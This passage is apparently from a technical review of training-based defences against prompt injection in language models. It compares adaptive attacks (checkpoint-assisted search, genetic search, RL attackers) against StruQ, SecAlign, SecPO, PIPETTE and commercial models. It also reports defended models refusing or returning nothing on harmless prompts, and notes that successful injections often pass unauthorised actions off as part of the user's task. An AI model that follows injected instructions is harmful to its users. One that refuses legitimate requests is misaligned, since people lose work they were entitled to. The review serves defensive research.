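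Better attacks explain only part of the rise from under 0.5% to between 10% and 25%. This test counted a summary with one extra word at the end as a successful attack, which the original test would not have done. The two tests also used different base models. The date attack counted as successful if the output contained anything in the format of a date, so a harmless summary that mentioned one could have been counted. Suri and McCrae replaced HOUYI's automatic rewriting with variants prepared with ChatGPT, which probably made their version less adaptive than the full framework. Even so, between 14 and 36 of the 144 injections worked against each single-task model, far too many to claim that these models are immune.

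They also report that models which wrote better summaries were easier to hijack. The ranking of the four models fits this, but four is a small sample, and they measured quality by overlap with reference summaries written by GPT-3.5. This measure favours GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was also the most vulnerable model.

### What pretraining leaves behind

The argument for Jatmo is that models learn to follow instructions through instruction training. A base model has had none, and fine-tuning it on a single task adds none, so the resulting model will not follow an injected instruction. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) repeats this argument as the method's key insight. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the ability to follow instructions comes only from instruction training.

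In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this assumption. They fine-tuned two base models on one narrow task at a time and then gave them general requests, such as a question about how the American states got their names. A judge model compared each answer with one from the same base model after ordinary instruction training. A score of 50% would mean the two sets of answers were equally good.

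| Fine-tuning task | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Writing Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Solving school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Writing poems from titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Writing recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Writing out chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems answered the question about the states in prose, as a chatbot would. Four of the five training tasks had this effect on both models. LoRA cannot be the cause, because Hewitt and colleagues adjusted all the weights.

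Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining already teaches a model which responses go with which instructions. They gave the models an instruction with two responses, its own and one to a different instruction. The base Llama model assigned the right response the higher probability 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the instruction-trained version. A base model still seldom produces such responses because it assigns an even higher probability to other continuations, such as a list of similar questions. Three handwritten rules can overcome this. They gradually raise the probability of ending the response, change the scores of 15 words and penalise repetition. With these rules and no further training, Llama-2-7B scored 24.4%.

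These experiments do not measure prompt injection, since the general request was the whole input and not a sentence inside an email. The difference may matter a great deal, because Hewitt and colleagues found that the model trained on maths problems kept to its training format for requests that resembled maths problems and behaved like a general chatbot for the rest. An email with one added sentence still looks mostly like an email, so a model trained on emails may keep to its task. If so, an attack should work better when it makes up more of the input. One of Jatmo's few failures fits this prediction, since the injection that succeeded against the product-review summariser was considerably longer than the rest of the input.

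Direct evidence that base models can follow injected instructions predates Jatmo. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning entry, the model had to repeat or capitalise sentences, and the final sentence contained a command. Most of the models had only been pretrained. The smallest could not do the task. Performance improved up to about 10^21 arithmetic operations of training, then worsened in every family of models. The researchers attribute this decline to larger models starting to follow the command. They measured only the probability of the correct text and did not count hijacked outputs. The models had also learned the task from a few examples in the prompt, which is a much weaker form of specialisation than fine-tuning.

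Suri and McCrae also blame pretraining, pointing to the tutorials and programming forums in the training text, though they did not test this explanation. Piet and colleagues noticed a related problem in their translation model, which was unstable at a temperature of 1. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a higher value gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The researchers suspected that the model wavered between its new task and its earlier tendency to continue text. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 helped.

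The assumption has probably become weaker since 2023. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, so a model sold as a base model may already have been trained on many instructions with their answers. They chose OLMo because its developers had not deliberately included such data, and it still learned to follow instructions when fine-tuned on poems or recipes. They advise developers to test a single-task model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

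### Starting from a model that already follows instructions

Piet and colleagues expected their method to fail on a model with instruction training, but they did not test this. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo in the HOUYI retest comes closest to a test, and every attack on it succeeded. But it is much larger than the other three models, and OpenAI's service did the fine-tuning. A cleaner experiment would apply the same fine-tuning and the same attacks to Llama 2 and its chat version, which has instruction training.

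Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, made a wider comparison using systems entered in a translation competition. They gave the systems questions to translate, with an added instruction to answer each question instead. General-purpose language models answered 46% of the time, compared with 26% for language models fine-tuned for translation. The judge model used to classify the outputs labelled 6% as answers even when there was no attack. When the attack imitated a finished translation followed by a new task, the rates were closer, at 39% and 31%. The fine-tuned models resisted both attacks better, but the comparison does not separate systems by whether their starting model already followed instructions.

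In an earlier study of the same kind of attack, *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) found signs that instruction training can help. Larger versions of GPT-3 and its instruction-trained counterpart often resisted the attack less well than mid-sized ones, but two later models with more instruction training reversed the trend. The researchers suggest that these models better understood the request to translate. This advantage depends on a written request in the prompt, which a Jatmo model doesn't receive. For a single-task model, the evidence favours starting from a base model but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from that choice.

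### Why a summariser is more exposed than a sorter

Chess was the exception in the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues. The model trained on chess games answered almost every request with a chess game, and they suspect that this is partly because the games begin in so few ways. The relevant quantity is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an output is. If p_i is the probability of output i, the entropy in bits is

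H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

The email sorter chooses among four labels, so the entropy of its output is at most 2 bits, reached when all four are equally likely. Summaries can begin in thousands of ways and continue in many more. If the explanation for chess is right, fine-tuning should keep a sorter to its four labels more reliably than it keeps a summariser to summaries, though none of these studies tested a sorter this way.

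A summariser also has to carry text from its input into its output, so an attacker may not need the model to obey an instruction. Piet and colleagues describe a competitor who writes one product review to make the summary call the product terrible. A false claim in that review could reach the summary through ordinary summarising. Even a partly successful attack helps the competitor, because one added sentence can mislead a shopper even if the rest of the summary is accurate. In the email sorter, by contrast, a label followed by an extra word matches none of the four accepted answers, so the program passes the email to a member of staff.

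A model trained only to sort emails has an advantage in resisting injections that ask for outputs outside its task. In a test where injections asked for a word that was never a valid label, none succeeded against Jatmo's three classification models. The researchers did not count cases in which an injection changed "negative" to "positive", so their result can't be used to estimate how often an altered email could change the label from "billing" to "refund".

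### One model for every task

A developer who uses an ordinary model can add a fifth label to the email sorter by editing a sentence in the prompt. With Jatmo, the developer has to relabel the examples, fine-tune the base model again and repeat the security tests. Each instruction in an application needs its own model, so the method doesn't work for chatbots, where users write a new request every time. But the finished model adds no delay, and because it performs only one task, a smaller and cheaper model is often enough.

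Fine-tuning seems to need less data than practitioners assumed. In *Other Approaches*, an online guide last updated in October 2024, Schulhoff calls it a highly effective defence that developers seldom use because it takes a lot of data and can be expensive. But Jatmo's news summariser matched its teacher model after training on 100 examples, and its product-review summariser worked well after 10.

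Finding a suitable base model may be harder. Piet and colleagues complained in 2023 that vendors were increasingly offering only models with instruction training. According to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, fine-tuned versions of davinci-002, the model behind all of Jatmo's original results, will shut down on October 23, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists a change, from May 2026, to the availability of the company's self-service fine-tuning. Under this change, existing fine-tuned models keep running only until OpenAI retires their base models. A developer who downloads an open base model such as Llama 2 can keep it indefinitely, but has to run and fine-tune it without the vendor's service.

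## How well does trained resistance hold against attackers who adapt?

Most of the near-zero rates that StruQ and SecAlign achieved were against static attacks. Such a rate is only a minimum. Let s_i(a) be 1 if the injected text a succeeds on test case i, and 0 if it fails. If testers try every text in a set S on each of n cases, and count a case as broken when any text succeeds, the attack success rate is

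R(S) = (1/n) Σ_i max_{a ∈ S} s_i(a)

Adding texts to the test set S can raise the attack success rate R(S) but cannot lower it. A real attacker can use any text, including those in a published test set, so the attacker's success rate is at least R(S) and could be as high as 100%. For example, if 200 emails with static injections all fail to get a refund from the email sorter, a customer can still try a different one. An adaptive test also covers only some of the possible texts, but its result is usually closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

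A low attack success rate on a static test also no longer distinguishes a resistant model from one that an adaptive attacker can easily divert. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static attacks had stopped working against newly released leading models by mid-2025.

### Breaking the trained defences

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, gave their attacker more access than any outsider would have: the defended model's weights, the full prompt and a series of checkpoints, copies of the model saved during its defensive fine-tuning. Early checkpoints are nearly as easy to divert as the undefended model and later ones are harder, so the attacker can work up to the finished model in small steps. The researchers tested StruQ and SecAlign on three instruction-trained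 models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They counted an attack as successful if the model printed a fixed word, as the original papers did.

The attack success rate reached 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. StruQ had already done badly against GCG, the search that uses a model's weights, but GCG's published success rates against SecAlign were close to zero. A second search method succeeded 80% of the time with the checkpoints and 0% without them.

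Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the developers' checkpoints, which developers don't normally share. They point out that cryptographers also assume an enemy who knows the whole system, since a defence that survives such an enemy should survive weaker ones. They also tested more realistic attackers. An attacker with only the undefended and defended weights, which are both public for many open models, can approximate the missing checkpoints. Some attack texts prepared on one model also worked on a defended model that its developers had released separately.

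Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an attacker can succeed without access to the model's weights. Their search attack on agents used only the model's responses. It made up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. They reported success rates above 90% against most of the twelve defences they tested. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly high failure rate for Meta SecAlign, more than 95% under the strongest adaptive attacks. Chen also led the work on Meta SecAlign.

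Chen and colleagues also repeated the AgentDojo test on a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The search succeeded in 81.3% of the 80 cases against the undefended model and 78.8% after Meta SecAlign training, a difference of two cases.

He, Wang and colleagues compared seven defences on AgentDojo in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), using two open models with 4 and 8 billion weights. They ran six kinds of adaptive attack in which the attacker sees only the outcome of each attempt. On the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for static ones. Three defences, including Meta SecAlign, had low attack success rates under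 static attack but rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack.

Some of the rise may come from the choice of test cases rather than from better attacks. He and colleagues measured the static rates on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they selected from the vulnerable ones. Any attack will succeed more often on cases already known to be vulnerable than on the full set. The 50% is therefore reasonable evidence that the defences can fail, but a poor estimate of how often they would fail on ordinary tasks.

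### Feedback on each token: SecOPD

Researchers have responded to these results with three new training methods. The first, from August 2026, addresses responses that are partly good and partly compromised. Suppose an email assistant summarizes a message well but then follows an injected instruction to add a sentence. SecAlign's training compares whole responses, so it can't mark the summary as right and the added sentence as wrong.

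Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, give the model feedback on each token instead. Each training example has a clean input and an attacked input, which differ only in the injection. The model being trained responds to the attacked input. A frozen copy from before the training then reads the clean input and calculates how probable it finds each token of that response. The score of token t is

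A_t = log π_0(z_t | clean input, z_<t) − log π_θ(z_t | attacked input, z_<t)

where z_t is the token, z_<t stands for the tokens before it, π_0 is the probability under the frozen copy and π_θ is the probability under the model being trained. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

In the invented numbers for the email sorter, the model gives "refund" a probability of 87% when it reads Dana's altered email, while the frozen copy gives it 11% when it reads the original. The score of "refund" is therefore log 0.11 − log 0.87, or about −2.1, and the score of "billing" is log 0.83 − log 0.12, or about +1.9. The frozen copy is also easy to divert, but it never sees the injection here. In a longer response, the tokens of the added sentence would score badly, while the tokens of the summary would still score well.

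Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on about 19,000 examples and tested it on SEP, a set of examples by Zverev and colleagues that the SecAlign study also used. Their strongest attacker was PISmith, a language model that learns to attack by reinforcement learning, using only the defended model's answers. The researchers trained a separate copy against each defended model, then allowed it 10 attempts on each of 1,024 cases.

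| Defence | Static attacks, SEP | PISmith, SEP | Static attacks, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per response | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

The fall from 94.0% to 9.0% was the best published result of its kind at the time, but a different attack succeeded much more often. In October, Chen and colleagues ran the genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second* on SecOPD's model, again on SEP and with access only to answers. With up to 800 attempts per case, it succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% for PISmith with 10 attempts. The attack method and the number of attempts both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

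The two papers also disagree on a static result. For Meta SecAlign on the same base model, Peng and colleagues report 28.9% on SEP, and Chen and colleagues report 2.9%. The dataset's official method counts an attack as successful by searching the response for a certain word. Both teams found this unreliable and replaced it with panels of judge models, but they used different panels, which may explain some of the gap. Both papers report 94.0% for PISmith.

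### A better reference and harder examples: SecPO

Peng and Chen worked on both SecOPD and SecPO, the second reply. SecPO keeps SecAlign's pairs of wanted and unwanted responses but changes the DPO loss. That loss compares the model being trained with a frozen copy that reads the same attacked input. The comparison is meant to stop training from damaging the model's general abilities. But Chen and colleagues point out that the frozen copy follows injections, so the loss also discourages the model from moving far from that behaviour.

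An ideal model would respond to an attacked input exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one. No such model exists. During training, however, its probabilities are easy to obtain, because the developer made the attacked input and still has the clean version. SecPO therefore gives the frozen copy the clean input:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean)] )

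Here x_inj is the input with the injection, x_clean is the same input without it, and the other symbols mean the same as in SecAlign's loss.

For Dana's email, the frozen copy now gives "billing" 83% and "refund" 11%, while the untrained model, which reads the altered email, gives them 12% and 87%. With β at 0.1, the number inside the outer brackets starts at about −0.4 instead of 0 and stays 0.4 lower than under DPO throughout training. The loss starts at 0.91 instead of 0.69. When "billing" has reached 87% and "refund" has fallen to 0.03%, the slope of the loss is about 0.35, compared with 0.27 under DPO, so the training still pushes harder. The difference is larger for injections that sway the frozen copy strongly and disappears for those that don't sway it at all. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the log probability of unwanted responses to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

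The second change is to the training examples. Meta SecAlign trains on static injections, whereas Chen and colleagues had an automated attacker make 240 attempts on each example against the current version of the model, then trained the model on the best attempt. Such adversarial training would have required too much computation for StruQ and SecAlign, using a search like GCG. The new search queries commercial language models instead of computing gradients from the model's weights. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 data-centre processors. The researchers reused the resulting examples to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took another 7 hours on 8 processors.

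Each change was tested against three attackers that had not been used in training. All three have access only to the model's answers. TAP and the genetic search had up to 800 attempts on each of 1,024 SEP cases, and PISmith had 10.

| Model and attacker | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | With harder examples | With harder examples and the SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
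| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The harder examples helped less on Qwen3.6-27B when the attacker had 800 attempts, perhaps because the search had optimised them against a different model. The new loss made up most of the difference. Chen and colleagues also repeated SecOPD's training with the harder examples, which cut the genetic search's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%.

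With up to 800 attempts, attackers broke SecPO in seven of the 80 AgentDojo cases (8.8%) and Meta SecAlign in 63 cases. This is a large improvement, especially since SecPO's training examples contained no agent tasks. However, all of the paper's AgentDojo figures include a second defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt, so the 8.8% does not come from training alone. On DTaP, another test of agents, 1,838 fixed attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against SecPO and 45.9% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

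Chen and colleagues found that many of the injections that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's own task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

The main results also assume that the attacker lacks the model's weights, although Chen and colleagues have published them. They argue that attacks built from the weights produce unreadable text, which a simple filter can catch, and report some improvement against GCG. Given Yang and colleagues' results, developers who run an openly available model would want to see an audit with full access before relying on the figures in the table.

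### More attacks, weaker defence: PIPETTE

Adversarial training needs a supply of successful attacks. In November 2026, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the June study, tested the natural assumption that a larger supply makes a stronger model. The team ran two automated attackers, PISmith and the older RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The team then trained a model on each set of attacks.

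The researchers tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attacks that were not used in training. One was static. The other two, TAP and the genetic search, had access only to the agent's behaviour and could make up to 250 and 248 attempts per case, respectively. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful of the three attacks broke. The last column shows results for the team's own attack generator.

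| Model and type of training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But in two of those three the difference was only one or two cases, and with 40 cases even the rates behind the 11 and the 19 each have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the team chose these 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Because the table covers only known weak spots, it can't show that more attacks generally make a defence worse, but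 it does give a reason to doubt that the number of attacks predicts the strength of the defence. PIPETTE's own collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, and models trained on it did best in every row.

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith and RL-Hammer kept finding the same few strategies and rewording them. Both have features meant to encourage variety, but these compare only the wording of attacks. To measure variety of strategy, the researchers had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each collection explained a set of unseen attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE's generator earns an extra reward for finding a new strategy. Help Net Security points out that nobody has checked these ratings against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that repetition is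 the only cause of the differences.

The second half of PIPETTE trains the model that has to resist the attacks. Before each action, the model must check whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on each token, but by a different route from SecOPD's. The injection stays in the input. The trainers add a note telling the model to ignore it, then replace this with a note telling the model to obey it, and compare how probable the model finds each token y of its response in the two cases:

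r(y) = log [ π_θ(y | input, note to ignore) / π_θ(y | input, note to obey) ]

A token that belongs to the user's task is more likely after the first note and earns a positive score. The notes appear only in training, when the trainers know where the injection is.

The genetic search succeeded in 70% of the 40 cases on Qwen3.6-27B without a defence, 30% with SecOPD and 5% with PIPETTE. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 17.5% without a defence, 12.5% with Meta SecAlign and 2.5% with PIPETTE. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is already trained to follow the company's instruction hierarchy, but the search still succeeded in 92.5% of the cases. PIPETTE's additional training cut this to 10%.

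Meta SecAlign's 12.5% in the PIPETTE test is far below the 89.1% that Chen and colleagues measured on the same Llama model. Their test asked for text answers, allowed more than three times as many attempts and used a different attacking model. The attacker in the PIPETTE test was a small model with 4 billion weights that used its standard instructions and had no knowledge of PIPETTE. According to He and colleagues, an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

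### Rates for Gemini, GPT and Claude

Companies that sell language models also train them against injection, on a larger scale and mostly without publishing their methods. A 2025 paper by Chongyang Shi and colleagues describes Google's work on Gemini, which Kurakin and colleagues summarise as further training that teaches the model to recognise attacks. Against attacks carried over from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail less than 1% of the time. Skilled people wrote these attacks, but the attacks are static when reused on a new model.

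Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether such scores meant the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an injection asks the model to use a tool in a way that is harmless but unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user wants to book a tutor. Because the injected task is harmless, the model can't pass the test merely by refusing dangerous requests. They turned off the filters that normally surround Gemini, so the results measure the model itself. The attacker was a group of agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model in the test. It could see the target's responses but not the target's reasoning, and it had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

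| Target model | Attack success, first 150 attempts | Attack success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Argon is far more resistant than the other models, but the attacker still diverted it in a third of the scenarios. The result depends heavily on which model attacks. When one of the three Flash models attacked instead, Argon resisted every scenario for 150 attempts. Attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 27% of the time when the same model attacked and 66% when Argon did. PIPETTE's figures may therefore understate how often attacks can succeed, because they come from a much weaker attacker. The same is true of any rate measured before a more capable attacking model is available.

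A product's other defences can lower the attack success rate. In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service with all its filters on, and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases within 25 attempts. This result can't be compared directly with the 97% in the table because the scenarios, the attacking model and the number of attempts differed.

The SecPO paper gives some independent figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. DTaP's fixed attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6, though the second figure comes from the benchmark's designers and the two models ran in different agent software. When attackers had up to 800 adaptive attempts on AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 was about as resistant as the SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B, which failed in 8.8% of cases. Chen and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 is at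 least a hundred times larger and note that it has several proprietary defences. Their comparison suggests that a small open model can match a commercial one on this test, but they don't consider prompt injection solved for either.

### From one attempt to many

Rates for one attempt, 10 attempts and 800 attempts invite conversion from one to another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

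P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, a developer would need a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

Attempts against a real model are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. If a program always picks the most probable token, sending the same email a hundred times gives the same result as sending it once. Cases also differ in difficulty. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that 1% of attempts succeed in every case, or that every attempt succeeds in one case out of a hundred and none succeed in the other 99. In the second situation, a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen case still have only a 1% chance of producing any success.

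Attacks against SecPO succeeded on seven of the 80 AgentDojo cases, and the median success came at attempt 96. If all 80 cases had been equally difficult and each attempt independent, the median would have been about 390. This suggests that a few cases were much easier than the rest, though seven is a small number to judge from.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who revises a failed text may make the next one more likely to succeed. The attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula predicts 26% after 320 attempts, but the attacker reached 34%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the prediction of 90% matches the result. This doesn't prove that the attempts were independent, because learning and differences in difficulty may have cancelled each other out.

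The formula is more useful when an attacker sends one fixed text to many unrelated targets. Yang and colleagues use it this way, to estimate the chance that a single attack text works on at least one of k different prompts. A fraudster who emails the same injected sentence to a hundred companies, each with its own sorter and instruction, comes closer to making a hundred independent attempts than a customer who keeps rewriting an email to one company.

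## What does the training teach the model, and what does it cost?

Fine-tuning may teach a model to separate instructions from data by their source, or merely to disregard text that looks like a command. Either model could have the same attack success rate, because in the usual tests every injected instruction comes from untrusted data and also looks like a command. The difference could show up on harmless requests. If a customer writes "Please refund the second charge", the email sorter needs that sentence to choose the label "refund". A model that disregards text resembling a command may miss the request, while one that goes by source will read it as part of the email.

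Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, distinguished between the two explanations by changing the source of a suspicious sentence. They wrote system messages for chatbots that must refuse certain requests, such as specific investment advice. They then added a sentence lifting the restriction, either in the user's message, which has no authority to lift it, or in the system message, which does. GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, those rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the source. The test had only 50 samples, and a system message that sets a restriction and then cancels it is ambiguous. Even so, training that taught the model to go by source should not have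 narrowed the gap between the two rates.

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training examples but isn't the one the trainers intended. Wang and colleagues found two when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples, in which the system message held the instruction and the user's message held the data. The first was that the model identified the instruction by the type of task rather than by which message it was in. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's responses hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training set raised its resistance to one group of attacks from 33% to 72%.

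The retrained model then relied on how close an instruction was to the start of the input. It resisted every attack in one test, but its score fell below 50% when the researchers put general remarks before the main instruction. A sorter's prompt has the same layout if it opens with a few lines about the company. Changing only the position number that the model receives for each token also weakened the resistance. Wang and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning with a large gap between the position numbers of the system message and those of the user's message. With the original training set, this raised resistance from 33% to 62% on one group of attacks, but only from 33% to 37% on another.

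### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts in StruQ and SecAlign. They tested both defences on instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, using only harmless prompts. To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for an answer to each. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The table shows how often the models failed to answer the first question and the second.

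| Model | MMLU: first / second | GPQA: first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% / 4% | 0% / 8% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6% / 90% | 14% / 66% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% / 34% | 4% / 50% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% / 2.3% | 24% / 16% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% / 62.2% | 14% / 34% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% / 89.6% | 6% / 74% |

The paper's abstract summarises this as a rise in rejections from below 10% to as high as 90%. The researchers counted a response as a rejection if they could not extract a valid answer from it, so the figures include empty and garbled responses as well as explicit refusals. For Llama 3, the prompt also put the second question in the part reserved for data, where both defences train the model to ignore instructions. The Mistral results are better evidence of a position shortcut because both questions were in the same instruction.

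The figures without the defense may come from questions asked one at a time, which would make the comparison less fair. But Li and colleagues also put five questions in each prompt. The undefended Mistral model's response rate stayed steady across the questions, while the StruQ version's dropped sharply from the second question on.

The abstract also reports that a single trigger word (a word common in attacks) can raise false refusals by up to 50%. But that figure comes from LakeraGuard, a separate detector, and each of the 113 harmless test prompts contained three trigger words. The effect on the fine-tuned models was smaller and less consistent. When asked whether each prompt was an injection, SecAlign's Llama model wrongly flagged 18, while the undefended Llama model flagged 8. Among the Mistral models, StruQ's flagged 17, the undefended one flagged 3, and SecAlign's flagged none.

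The third claim is that accuracy falls by up to 40% on topics outside the defence's training data. The paper's averages over three exams fall by at most 18.8 percentage points, from 31.6% to 12.8% for StruQ on Llama 3. Li and colleagues did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the fall may have another cause. The paper describes the topic test as using single questions, but for three of the four defended models the averages match those from the two-question test, so the position effect may explain part of the fall. StruQ's Llama model also wrote much shorter responses, which could lower its accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

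### Style can outweigh a role label

These experiments measure a model's responses, from which we can infer what it has learned. Ye and colleagues instead examined the internal states of four open models, with 20 to 120 billion weights, using the classifier they had trained on identical passages under different role labels. They measured how the models represented user-written text from 200 real conversations, first with its correct label and then labelled as tool output, the role in which injected instructions usually reach an agent.

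The probability of the user role stayed between 76% and 88%, when it should have fallen to nearly zero if the models relied on the label. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. A plain statement that some text came from the user could also make the model represent it as user text. The probability of the system role fell steadily with distance from the start of the input, and inserting more system labels made no difference. This fits the second shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

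Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks. They did not examine StruQ or SecAlign, so it remains unclear whether training with reserved separators gives a model a better internal record of where text came from. They suggest using their classifier to test this.

Recognising attacks by their content can make a model less useful. If the model can't identify who wrote a request to upload a file, it can resist attacks only by treating all such requests as suspect, including those from its user.

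### A model that does nothing scores as safe

An attack success rate doesn't measure this kind of damage. If the email sorter returned an empty answer to every email, no attacker could get a refund and its attack success rate would be 0%.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign had produced something close to this, although the original SecAlign paper had reported almost no loss of usefulness. When they applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the model as an agent on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 0%, but the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 58 of 97 to 6.

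SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction last, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last in its input. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system message, so the model ignored the user and often returned nothing.

Detecting this takes two measures besides the attack success rate. For each attacked case i, let u_i be 1 if the model completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and let c_j be the same for each clean case j. With n attacked cases and m clean ones, the two measures are

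task completion under attack = (1/n) Σ_i u_i

task completion on clean inputs = (1/m) Σ_j c_j

Invented results for four versions of the email sorter show why all three measures are necessary:

| Sorter | Attack success | Correct under attack | Correct on clean emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87% | 12% | 95% |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never answers an email containing a command | 0% | 0% | 80% |
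| Ignores injected instructions | 2% | 92% | 94% |

If we measure only attack success, the two sorters that withhold answers look better than the one that works. Testing on clean emails reveals the failure of the sorter that never answers. It also shows that the sorter that rejects commands fails on genuine requests such as "Please refund the second charge". Clean emails don't reveal that sorter's other problem, which is that anyone who can insert a command into an email can stop that email from being sorted.

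Task completion under attack can't replace the attack success rate, because an agent can finish the user's task and also carry out the attacker's instruction. A classifier can't do both, since it gives only one label.

### How much usefulness can training preserve?

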